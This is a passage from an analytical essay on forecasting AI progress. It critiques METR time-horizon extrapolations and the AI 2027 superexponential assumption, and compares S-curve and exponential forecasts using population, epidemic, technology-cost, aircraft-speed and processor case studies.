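Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The horizon therefore grows exponentially as long as the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, and it would be infinite only if the error rate were zero.

A weaker version of METR's argument still holds. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length without ever having an infinite horizon. If a forecaster redefined the horizon as the length at which AI stops outperforming people, it could become infinite in a finite time. But this is a different measure from the one METR has been publishing. The argument also has the same weakness as the slogan that all exponentials become S-curves, because it gives no date for when the curve would steepen.

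### The ten per cent in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. It made the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth famous. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could do the work of a company's best programmers. The forecasters put about 40% of the weight on exponential growth and another 40% on growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

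Such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.65. The infinite series of doublings takes 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, the total is 90 months, and at 15% it is 30.

The writer titotal, a computational physicist, noticed that the starting point does not appear in this calculation. An AI with a time horizon of a nanosecond would reach infinity in the same 45 months as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The original model also used exactly 10% in every simulation, with no range of uncertainty, although few of its assumptions affected the result more. (The forecasters later revised this.)

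titotal found the forecasters' reasons for the 10% unconvincing. The forecasters suggested, for example, that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it much more for AI models, because they rely on examples and there are far fewer of long projects.

The model also added a separate speed-up from AI's help with research, even to its "exponential" curve. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the result was that research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools over those years at between 3% and 30%.

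Events since then have supported *AI 2027*'s scenario more than its equations. Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is running several months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters were right to expect AI to speed up AI research soon, and a forecaster who ignored that possibility would have done worse. But their success doesn't confirm the 10% figure. Epoch AI tested various curves on recent measures of ability and found that several faster-than-exponential ones fit well, so the data could not determine a growth rate. This was titotal's main point, since curves that fit the same past data can reach infinity in 2030 or stay at a few months.

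### A default for every input

A causal forecast of AI progress needs estimates of at least five quantities: how fast training compute will grow, what share of progress comes from algorithms, how much researchers matter relative to experiments, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much AI helps at each level of ability. Forecasters have to estimate these from a single history of AI, in which most of the inputs rose together, and a few disputed measurements from inside two companies. If a forecast is the product of five such numbers and each is 50% too high, the result is too high by a factor of 7.6. Independent errors of that size would partly cancel, but would still typically leave the forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

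Forecasters who model the causes of AI progress must still choose a default for the causes themselves, such as chip supply after 2026. Keeping Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time until 2030 assumes continuation, while lengthening it a little each year damps the trend. Stopping growth when the money or power runs out assumes an S-curve, which requires the forecaster to make a difficult estimate of the ceiling.

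Still, a default is easier to defend for some inputs than for AI progress as a whole. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them, so forecasters can use those orders and building projects to estimate computing power for the next year or two. Electricity supply and corporate investment have long histories against which to check a forecast. A causal model also helps forecasters identify which news should change their forecast. If the big cloud companies cut their spending, forecasters can work out roughly when this will affect training compute, whereas a curve fitted to benchmark scores will not change until the scores do.

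AI's own contribution to research has almost no track record, yet it makes the most difference to forecasts more than a few years ahead. Open Philanthropy's report describes an "ignorance story", in which someone who doesn't understand why economic growth sped up in the past should neither expect it to speed up again nor rule that out. The same attitude suits the feedback in AI research. A forecaster can run the model with b below zero, at zero and above zero, and publish all three results. Publishing a single date means picking one value of b, and there is currently little evidence for preferring it to the others.

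## Whether a slowdown can be seen in the data before it comes

Growth on an S-curve barely slows until it has covered a good part of the distance to its ceiling, and then it slows quickly. An approaching slowdown is therefore hard to see in the data. People who expect AI progress to continue often point out that the data show no sign of one, but this is weak evidence that none is coming. Sceptics who look through the same data for the first hint of a slowdown face the same difficulty.

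### How small the early signal is

A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 - y/K), so it falls behind an exponential that starts out identical but never slows. The exponential is higher by a factor of

1/(1 - y/K)

When growth that follows a logistic S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with the same initial growth rate is only 11% too high. The forecaster also has to estimate that growth rate from the same data, which hides part of the gap. For example, a forecaster might have ten exact measurements, one per doubling time, with the last at 10% of the ceiling. If the forecaster fits a straight line to them on a logarithmic chart, the last point is only about 4% below the line. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the forecaster is trying to estimate the strength of a slowing effect that may not be visible in the early data.

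The last column of the table shows the typical error at which ten such measurements would give a forecaster about an even chance of telling the logistic curve from an exponential at the usual 95% standard.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Doubling times left until the inflection point | Largest typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 11% | 3.2 | 3% |
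| 25% | 33% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 50% | 100% | 0 | 19% |

AI measurements are much less accurate than this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a typical error of roughly 40%. If every measurement had an independent error of that size, a forecaster would need about 40 measurements to have an even chance of detecting the slowdown by the time the curve reached its inflection point. METR's errors are not fully independent, because it tests different models on many of the same tasks.

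A straight line so far is weak evidence that there is no ceiling nearby. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the ceiling is ten times the present level and that there is no ceiling. Ten measurements with errors of 10% would typically move those odds only to about 55 to 45 in favor of no ceiling. If the possible ceiling were instead twice the present level, the same measurements would typically give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. Good data can therefore rule out a ceiling just above the present level, but that guarantees only another doubling or two.

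The slowdown then comes quickly. A logistic curve rises from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in 3.2 of its original doubling times, which is 20 months at METR's long-run pace of 196 days per doubling and only nine months at the 89-day pace since 2024. In that time the logistic curve grows fivefold, while an exponential would grow ninefold. Udny Yule's 1925 address, which Shulman reprints in part, gives the time the curve takes to rise from 25% to 75% of its ceiling, which also works out to 3.2 doubling times.

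Yule noted that only experience could show whether real growth has the logistic curve's symmetry, and some other S-curves give even less warning of a slowdown. Suppose a quantity y with ceiling K grows at the proportional rate r(1 - (y/K)^4), where r is its original growth rate. At half its ceiling, it still grows at 94% of that original rate. The exponential that matches its early growth is less than 2% too high at that point, even though the quantity can double only once more.

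### How far off a fitted ceiling can be

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured these errors by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated S-curve data with added random noise. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

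This is encouraging for forecasters who already have data for half the curve, but those asking whether a slowdown is coming usually have much less. The rule also assumes that the data come from an S-curve with a fixed ceiling, because the simulated data did.

*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) discusses a simulation by Constance Crozier in which the early forecasts of a plateau were badly wrong. It describes the same problem in fitting curves to the effects of drugs, where the rule was that the data should reach at least 95% of the maximum effect. A pharmacologist can often get such data by raising the dose until the effect stops growing, but a forecaster has to wait until the trend has nearly levelled off.

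Noise includes real departures from the curve as well as measurement error. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the example of the Second World War, when nobody received a Nobel Prize for several years. The record of prizes is exact, but those years are still far from the curve. He estimates that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data by 2007, and he warns that the fitted ceiling tends to be too low, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he usually fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, within reason.

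Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the error he would expect at 95% confidence, and that he had been unlucky. That is a fair defence of one forecast, but if fitted ceilings are usually too low, a forecaster who fits an S-curve to AI data should expect the curve to level off too early.

Modis also responds to the objection that a new invention could always break the curve. He argues that if competitors launched powerful new products throughout the period covered by the data, the curve already allows for more of them. In his view, only an unprecedented kind of event would justify doubting the forecast. Sceptics could say the same about AI, since new training methods have appeared throughout its recent history. But it is hard to decide which events count as new before they happen.

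### Three ceilings for one population

The American population shows how little a good fit to past data can reveal about the future. Pearl and Reed meant their ceiling of 197 million to reflect how many people a fixed area could support. They thought a true law of population growth should give at least a rough idea of the population a thousand years ahead, barring a cataclysm.

By their estimate, the country had already reached 47% of that ceiling in 1910, the last census they used. After the 1940 count fell short of the curve, Pearl and colleagues lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The refitted curve had a typical error of 0.9 million people across the sixteen censuses, compared with 1.4 million for the original. The researchers said they did not yet know which curve would better forecast the 1950 population.

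The table compares both forecasts with the census counts in *U.S. Population Data*, in millions.

| Year | Original curve | Refitted curve | Census | Error of the original | Error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 | -2% | -5% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 | -11% | -15% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 | -23% | -27% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 | -34% | -38% |

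The refitted curve had thirty more years of data and a closer fit, but its forecasts were worse for every later census. The 1940 count was low mainly because Americans had fewer children during the Depression and few immigrants arrived. In the fitted curve, this made the country appear nearer its limit. The baby boom followed the war, and immigration rose again from the late 1960s. The capacity of the land, which was supposed to set the limit, had little to do with either change.

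These data more than satisfied Debecker and Modis's conditions. In 1940 the refitted curve had reached 72% of its ceiling and matched every census to within about 5%. According to the rule of thumb, the true ceiling should have been at most about 221 million. The population passed that level before 1980 and kept growing. The rule failed because the population wasn't following a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, and no one could have learned this from the data to 1940.

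A later fit to the censuses up to 2000 gives a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice either earlier figure. It also gives a 1790 population of 7.8 million, about double the actual number, so there is little reason to trust its ceiling either. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, write that early studies had found the logistic model "wanting" for whole populations, and they instead study births and deaths, which together drive population growth.

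### Birth rates that kept falling

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes United Nations birth rate projections for countries where the rate was falling steadily. Each new projection assumed the decline would slow from then on, but it usually continued at the same pace.

A fall in the birth rate must slow eventually, because the rate can't go below zero. But zero is too distant a limit to help predict when. For decades UN demographers used a closer limit, expecting birth rates to settle near 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself in the long run. But parents don't choose the size of their families to keep the population stable, so nothing made the decline stop there. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023.

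Alexander thinks the decline in South Korea's birth rate may have ended in 2025, though rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. If so, forecasts that South Korea's rate would level off have finally come true after many failures. A forecaster who repeats the same prediction every year will eventually be right, so one such success is weak evidence that the method works.

Pearl and Reed estimated their limit from the curve, while the UN took its limit from a theory of where birth rates should settle. Neither had a mechanism that would stop the trend at that level.

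### When the ceiling can be counted

Epidemics sometimes provide such a mechanism. In a closed group where everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour, the share of susceptible people who eventually catch a disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 - e^(-Rz)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2, 80% of the group will catch the disease. If R is 4, 98% will. A forecaster who counts 1,000 susceptible people and knows only that R is between 2 and 4 can therefore put the ceiling between about 800 and 980 before the curve has started to bend.

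The measles epidemic in the Faroe Islands in 1846 came close to these conditions. About 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants fell ill within months. Peter Panum, a Danish physician who investigated the outbreak, found that old people who had caught measles in the previous epidemic, in 1781, were still immune. Measles is so infectious that it reaches nearly everyone who isn't immune. Anyone who knew this could have estimated the final total from the islanders' ages and medical histories, without any case counts from the epidemic. Nobody made that forecast in advance, so the case supports forecasting from the mechanism only in hindsight.

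*Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 case counts from 4 to 20 March 2020, then repeated the fits with some days left out. Leaving out the most recent days changed the forecasts more than leaving out the earliest ones, so an error in the last count could distort the whole projection. Every curve explained more than 99% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, so a forecaster could not have used the quality of the fit to tell whether the predicted ceiling on cases was accurate.

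*Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* combined records from many countries to compensate for the shortage of data. It estimated that the US epidemic would end with 1,760,569 cases and reach 99% of that total by 16 July 2020. The official count passed the predicted total around the beginning of June and eventually exceeded 100 million. The paper had warned that early forecasts of an epidemic are often "futile and misleading".

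The COVID-19 epidemic in the United States slowed in the spring of 2020 because people stayed at home, and it picked up again when they went out. More than 300 million people could still catch the disease, so a shortage of susceptible people did not cause the slowdown. Counting susceptible people gives the right ceiling only if such a shortage is what slows the epidemic. For AI, even a good estimate of the remaining chips or training data would give the wrong date for a slowdown if something else, such as a loss of investor confidence, slowed progress first.

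### A range for the ceiling

Despite these failures, forecasters still have reason to include a ceiling. Using an exponential in effect sets the ceiling at infinity, which is certainly too high. Someone who has woken up every morning so far can safely predict that they will wake up tomorrow, but not that they will wake up every morning for the next hundred years.

People who object to exponential forecasts therefore reasonably ask forecasters to state a range for the ceiling, or to say they think it is too distant to matter over the forecast period. Suppose a forecaster thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times the present level. On the four resulting S-curves, the level after three of the original doubling times would be between 4.7 and 8 times the present one, and only the lowest ceiling would make much difference. After ten doubling times, it would be between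 10 and 929 times the present level. There would be a one in four chance of passing the inflection point within 3.2 doubling times, and an even chance within 6.6.

The width of the range can't come from the fitted curve alone, because the curve's margin of error assumes that its shape is right. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) took a better approach to population, starting from the latest UN forecast and estimating its likely error from the errors of past UN forecasts. Forecasters of AI progress have few past forecasts of a ceiling to learn from, but the record of fitted ceilings in other fields suggests that the range should be very wide. The original ceiling for the US population was too low by at least 84 million people, and the COVID-19 estimate was too low by a factor of more than fifty.

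With a range that wide, a forecast ten doublings ahead depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thought the low ceilings were to begin with.

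## What studies of many technologies show

A forecaster can learn little about a trend's ceiling from that trend alone, so it may be better to look at similar trends in other technologies. Several research groups have collected such trends and tested simple rules on them by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. Their results conflict. Forecasts that assume steady exponential improvement predict costs fairly well for about a decade, but in the main test on technical performance they did worse than forecasts that assumed no change.

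### Falling with time or with production

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used six rules to forecast the inflation-adjusted unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, but later researchers applied his law to whole technologies.

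Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining both laws fit past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which happens every three years. Cost then falls by about 7% a year, and either law describes it. If cumulative production slowed to doubling every six years, Wright's law would predict a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. The database contains too few such slowdowns to show which law is right. AI forecasters have the same difficulty separating the effects of compute and algorithms, which also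 advanced together.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) again found little difference between the laws, this time for 51 products and technologies. Its forecasts from Wright's law used the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

None of the six rules included a ceiling or a damped trend, so ranking them doesn't test continuation against either. The size and direction of their errors are more informative.

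### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large those errors should be. They used the natural logarithm of cost, in which a fall of 0.10 is roughly a 10% fall, and assumed that it follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, and μ, the drift, is its average yearly change. The random shock n has a typical size of K. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock shifts the whole future path. Someone who fits a straight line instead expects the cost to return to it.

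To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and adds that average to the latest value τ times. The forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The average is also slightly wrong, because it includes m years of past shocks, and the forecaster repeats this mistake in every year of the forecast. That adds K²τ²/m. Together they give

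typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 3.6 times K with a 33-year record and 5.5 times K with a five-year record. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the corresponding errors are 5.7 and 10 times K. The second source of error exceeds the first once the forecast period is longer than the record. Armstrong and his colleagues recommended damping in that situation, but this formula only widens the range and leaves the central forecast on the trend.

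In practice, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because shocks tended to persist. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. With that fraction written as θ, the expected squared error becomes

K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m - 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) - 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

The paper's worked example is the price of solar modules, with a drift of -0.10, K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price is expected to fall by 1 over ten years, so the median forecast is 37% of the starting price. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.73, so the forecast could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

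| Years ahead | Median price, as a share of the starting price | 95% range | Chance that the price is higher than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 49% to 137% | 22% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% to 153% | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% to 153% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% to 130% | 4% |

The chance of a higher price falls over time because the total drift grows in proportion to the number of years, while the errors from new shocks grow more slowly. In the model, the drift never ends, so a permanent stop in the trend would be counted as a series of unfavorable shocks.

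### Six thousand forecasts, many of them about milk

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Each hindcast used only the five most recent yearly changes. Some of the trends broke during the period, and the errors include those breaks. Even so, the errors grew with how far ahead the forecast reached, much as the model predicts. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts were not significantly too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

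This is good evidence against damping the trend in these technologies over the first decade. If their progress had usually slowed, forecasts that kept the full trend would have been too optimistic on average. Full trends often overshot in the forecasting competitions, but most of those series were not about technology.

The forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tested in most detail. This suggests that the drift was fairly stable and that a recent speed-up is often noise. It favours METR's long-run doubling time over the shorter one since 2024, even though Cotra's January forecast was too cautious.

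The evidence is much thinner at long range than the total suggests. Only 26 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data have enough data for a ten-year hindcast, and only nine for a 20-year one. The longest series, with 79 years of data, is the cost of American milk. It accounts for about a fifth of all the hindcasts and for 54 of the 121 that reach 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but the 20-year results still come from only nine technologies.

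### Long waits and sudden jumps

Cost can keep falling after a product has stopped improving, so it is an imperfect guide to capability. In 2005, Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve against the performance of 14 technologies in four markets. For most of them, performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped.

Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting method called Step And Wait in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). The method uses a technology's past and data from other technologies to estimate how large its next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. They tested it on 25 technologies used in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each one, they recorded the best product on sale, by a measure such as lumens per watt or dots per square inch, and held back the last five years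 of data. The table gives the median errors when each method used only past performance.

| Forecast | Error in logarithms | Typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

The exponential trend was the least accurate, even though Sood and colleagues had adjusted it to start from the latest observation. The logistic curve did much better but was still less accurate than the forecast of no change. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the exponential trend and 0.31 for the logistic curve.

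This is the strongest result against continuation in any of these collections, but it comes from a single test period. Most of the forecasts covered 2005 to 2009, which included a severe recession. Some of the technologies were also old and rarely improved. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years between improvements on average, compared with 1.3 years for magnetic storage and 1.9 years for fibre optics. Over five years, steps as close together as those last two look much like a steady trend. METR's time horizon also rises in steps, because it can only increase when a developer releases a better model, but in 2025 the steps were months apart.

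### One design or the whole field

Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) that each technology's performance improves exponentially in the long run, at its own roughly constant rate. Progress can look like an S-curve over short periods, but usually only one company's product or one component has levelled off. The economist Rebecca Henderson, for instance, found that an apparent flattening in a chip-making technique did not last.

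Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as a technology. Sood and colleagues treat liquid-crystal and plasma screens as separate technologies. Magee's group tracks the best performance achieved in a broader "domain", which includes every design that performs the same function using the same body of knowledge. Sood's results are therefore a better guide for forecasting base models alone, and Magee's for forecasting AI as a whole.

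The group had direct measurements for about 30 domains. It estimated improvement rates for 1,757 others from patents, using the finding that patents in faster-improving domains tend to be more central in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for some network-management software. If the top figure is read as yearly growth, performance doubles about every seven months, close to METR's long-run pace. But nobody has measured performance in most of these domains, so the estimates can't show how long such a pace lasts.

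S-curves have done better in recent work on adoption. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of technologies spreading and found that a lopsided S-curve explained nearly 95% of the variation. Standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low, sometimes even with 30% of the curve visible, which is consistent with Modis's warning about his own fits. The uncertainty ranges in Wagenvoort's corrected forecasts were fairly accurate but very wide. For example, the 90% range for world solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year.

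### Which technologies get into a database

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies and fallen exponentially for only a select group. They know of no evidence for the cost floors that energy modellers often assume, and solar prices have repeatedly fallen below such floors. But solar power is one of the select group, which people learned only by watching its price fall.

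The databases over-represent technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data, and people rarely keep such records for a product that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and corn. They judged this from each technology's whole record, including the years they then held out to test their forecasts. This could have excluded a technology that improved for seven years and then got worse for ten, which is the kind of case someone forecasting AI needs to see.

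The end dates matter too. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making chemicals from oil.

*The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, also lists data selection among the common faults of technology forecasts. More studies of the same database won't correct that fault. Nagy, Farmer and Lafond drew on largely the same data, and Way and colleagues rely on their tests, so these studies are roughly one body of evidence.

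The record still has some use for forecasting AI despite this selection. Many of the technologies it leaves out never improved, so they are a poor comparison for AI, which has improved rapidly for years. The missing cases that matter are technologies that improved for several years and then stopped, and nobody knows how many there were.

### How often a trend stops

One collection has the opposite bias. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, describes 11 long records of performance, including the efficiency of tractors, the span of bridges and the temperature at which superconductors work. AI Impacts judged by eye where progress had stopped, and counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21.

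Eighteen plateaus in about 460 years of progress is a rate of 3.9% a year. At that rate, a trend has an 8% chance of stopping within two years, about the same as the chance of a new AI winter calculated earlier and well below the Lindy rule's 22%. If the damped trend used this rate, its parameter φ would be about 0.96 per year, and total future growth would equal about 25 years of growth at the current pace.

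Since AI Impacts was looking for examples of stopping, 3.9% may be too high for technologies in general. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerator energy, were only slowdowns. But a plateau had to last several years to count, so the rate leaves out short pauses.

The fastest trend in the collection, the record for light intensity, is the closest match to AI's speed. Lasers raised the record by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, doubling it every 176 days, but it then stayed flat for 19 years.

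Progress can also jump ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, such as the first nuclear weapons. Many of these trends were chosen because researchers suspected a jump. The blog post *a prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that problem by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. It estimates that about one in ten technologies ever has a jump that large, and that a randomly chosen technology has roughly a 0.1% chance of one each year. These estimates rely on one person's judgment of each case, based mostly on encyclopedia entries.

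A technology's rate of improvement can rise steadily instead of jumping once. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six long records of computing, storage and data transmission. Nagy and Farmer's 2013 paper cites this work as evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Grace's collection includes a warning about extending such curves. The size of British warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was several times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money, and no one built a larger ship for about 40 years.

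### Two, five, ten and twenty years

Farmer and Lafond's results can also give rough odds for a fast technology with a short record. They found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and in the fast ones K was usually about 0.8 times the yearly improvement. The second column of the table uses that ratio and a seven-year record, like AI's since 2019, to estimate the chance that progress averages less than half its past rate. In the model, progress is equally likely to average more than one and a half times that rate. The third column uses AI Impacts' rate of plateaus.

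| Years ahead | Progress averages less than half its past rate | A plateau has begun | Technologies with long enough records in Farmer and Lafond's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 53 |
| 5 | 20% | 18% | 48 |
| 10 | 17% | 33% | 26 |
| 20 | 14% | 55% | 9 |

The second column falls because the underlying trend never ends in the model, so good and bad years increasingly cancel out. The third rises because every additional year brings another chance of stopping. Over two years, the main risk is an ordinary run of slow progress. At ten years, the estimates differ by a factor of two, and the databases omit too many of the trends that stopped to resolve the difference. At 20 years, the record doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

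These odds also depend on calendar years being the right unit, which is doubtful for AI. All but six of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies improved by about 10% a year or less. At 10% a year, 20 years of progress is fewer than three doublings, and METR's time horizon grows by the same factor in about 19 months at its long-run pace. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53, halved about every ten months, but its record covers only 13 years.

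If trends end because of events such as wars, recessions and changes of fashion, their length is best measured in years, and AI's speed doesn't matter much. If they end because growth uses something up, doublings are the better unit, and AI could go through as many doublings in less than two years as a typical technology did in its 20-year record. Even measured in doublings, the fastest trends show that a long run is possible. The cost of a transistor halved about 27 times over 38 years of data, and the record for light intensity doubled 33 times before it stalled. By comparison, METR's time horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

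## Aircraft speed, processor speed, transistor counts and solar power

Four well-documented trends help explain why particular trends ended and how their last years looked to people at the time, which averages over many technologies don't. The aircraft speed record and processor clock speed both stopped rising after decades of growth. The number of transistors on a chip is still growing. Annual solar installations worldwide exceeded official projections for about two decades, but are now expected to fall in 2026.

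For each trend, we can apply the defaults to the data available at a past date. The exponential and damped trends below both start from the average growth rate up to that date, and the damped trend uses a φ of 0.9 per year. The S-curve is the forecast of someone who thinks growth is about to slow. Its inflection point is the date of the forecast, so its ceiling is twice the level on that date.

### A record that has stood since 1976

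Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record, 41 km/h, in Paris in 1906. In April 1939 a German pilot reached 755 km/h in a Messerschmitt with a piston engine and a propeller. A forecaster who predicted then that propeller aircraft were close to their limit would have been right. No piston-engined aircraft officially beat that speed for 30 years, and the fastest one since was only 13% faster. But the same forecast would have been wrong about aircraft in general, because a British jet reached 976 km/h in November 1945.

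Jets soon seemed to be near a limit of their own. Time's *Science at the Barrier* describes how a Lockheed P-80R beat the British speed record by less than 8 mph in 1947, using half its engine's thrust to gain the last 70 mph. Lockheed's designer, Clarence Johnson, said that beyond this speed "the drag curve is almost vertical". Less than four months later, Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in the rocket-powered Bell X-1. *Probing the Sky* explains that a rocket plane got there first because turbojets of the 1940s already ran close to the highest temperatures their metals could stand.

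Johnson was right about the P-80R. He later led the design of the jet that reached 3,332 km/h in 1965, more than three times the P-80R's speed.

Straight-line forecasts also did badly in this period. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 added 19 years of progress at that rate in a single flight, and from then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from 1955 would have predicted about 1,570 km/h for 1965, less than half the true figure. Extending the faster trend from 1965 would have given about 5,670 km/h for 1976, but the record a Lockheed SR-71 set that year, which still stands, was 3,530 km/h.

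In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives two reasons why aircraft speed stopped rising there: ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air, reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

The first reason is doubtful, because engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, though at greater expense. The uncrewed Lockheed X-7, which tested ramjets in the 1950s, flew at more than four times the speed of sound, or about 4,500 km/h at high altitude. A rocket plane, the X-15, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an air-breathing engine. None of them counts for the official record, which is for crewed jets. Heat was a real problem, since air friction at these speeds heats an aircraft enough to weaken aluminium, and Lockheed had to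 build the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

Lack of demand explains more of the plateau in aircraft speed than physical limits do. Ballistic missiles and spy satellites took over much of the work for which governments might have wanted faster aircraft. Airlines found supersonic flight expensive, and many countries banned it over land because of the noise. An engineer in 1965 who knew the physics perfectly would still have set the ceiling too high unless they had also predicted what air forces would pay for.

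The defaults' accuracy depends heavily on the date of the forecast. In 1939 official speed records went back 32 years, so the Lindy rule put the median end of the trend in 1971, only five years before the last record. The exponential trend since 1913 gave 2,860 km/h for 1965, which was 14% too low, while the damped trend gave only 1,160 km/h. The exponential trend's success was partly luck, because starting it in 1906, when early aircraft were improving very quickly, gives more than 7,700 km/h.

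A forecaster who used the same methods in 1965 would have predicted speeds that were too high. The exponential trend passes 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, in about 2004. The Lindy rule gave only a 16% chance that the trend would end by 1976. Even the damped trend, which was far too low when projected from 1939, was more than 50% too high when projected from 1965.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

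A processor's clock sets the pace at which it works. At 1 gigahertz (GHz) it ticks a billion times a second, and on each tick some of the chip's transistors, its tiny electronic switches, turn on or off. The power this takes is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the transistor has to move for each volt.

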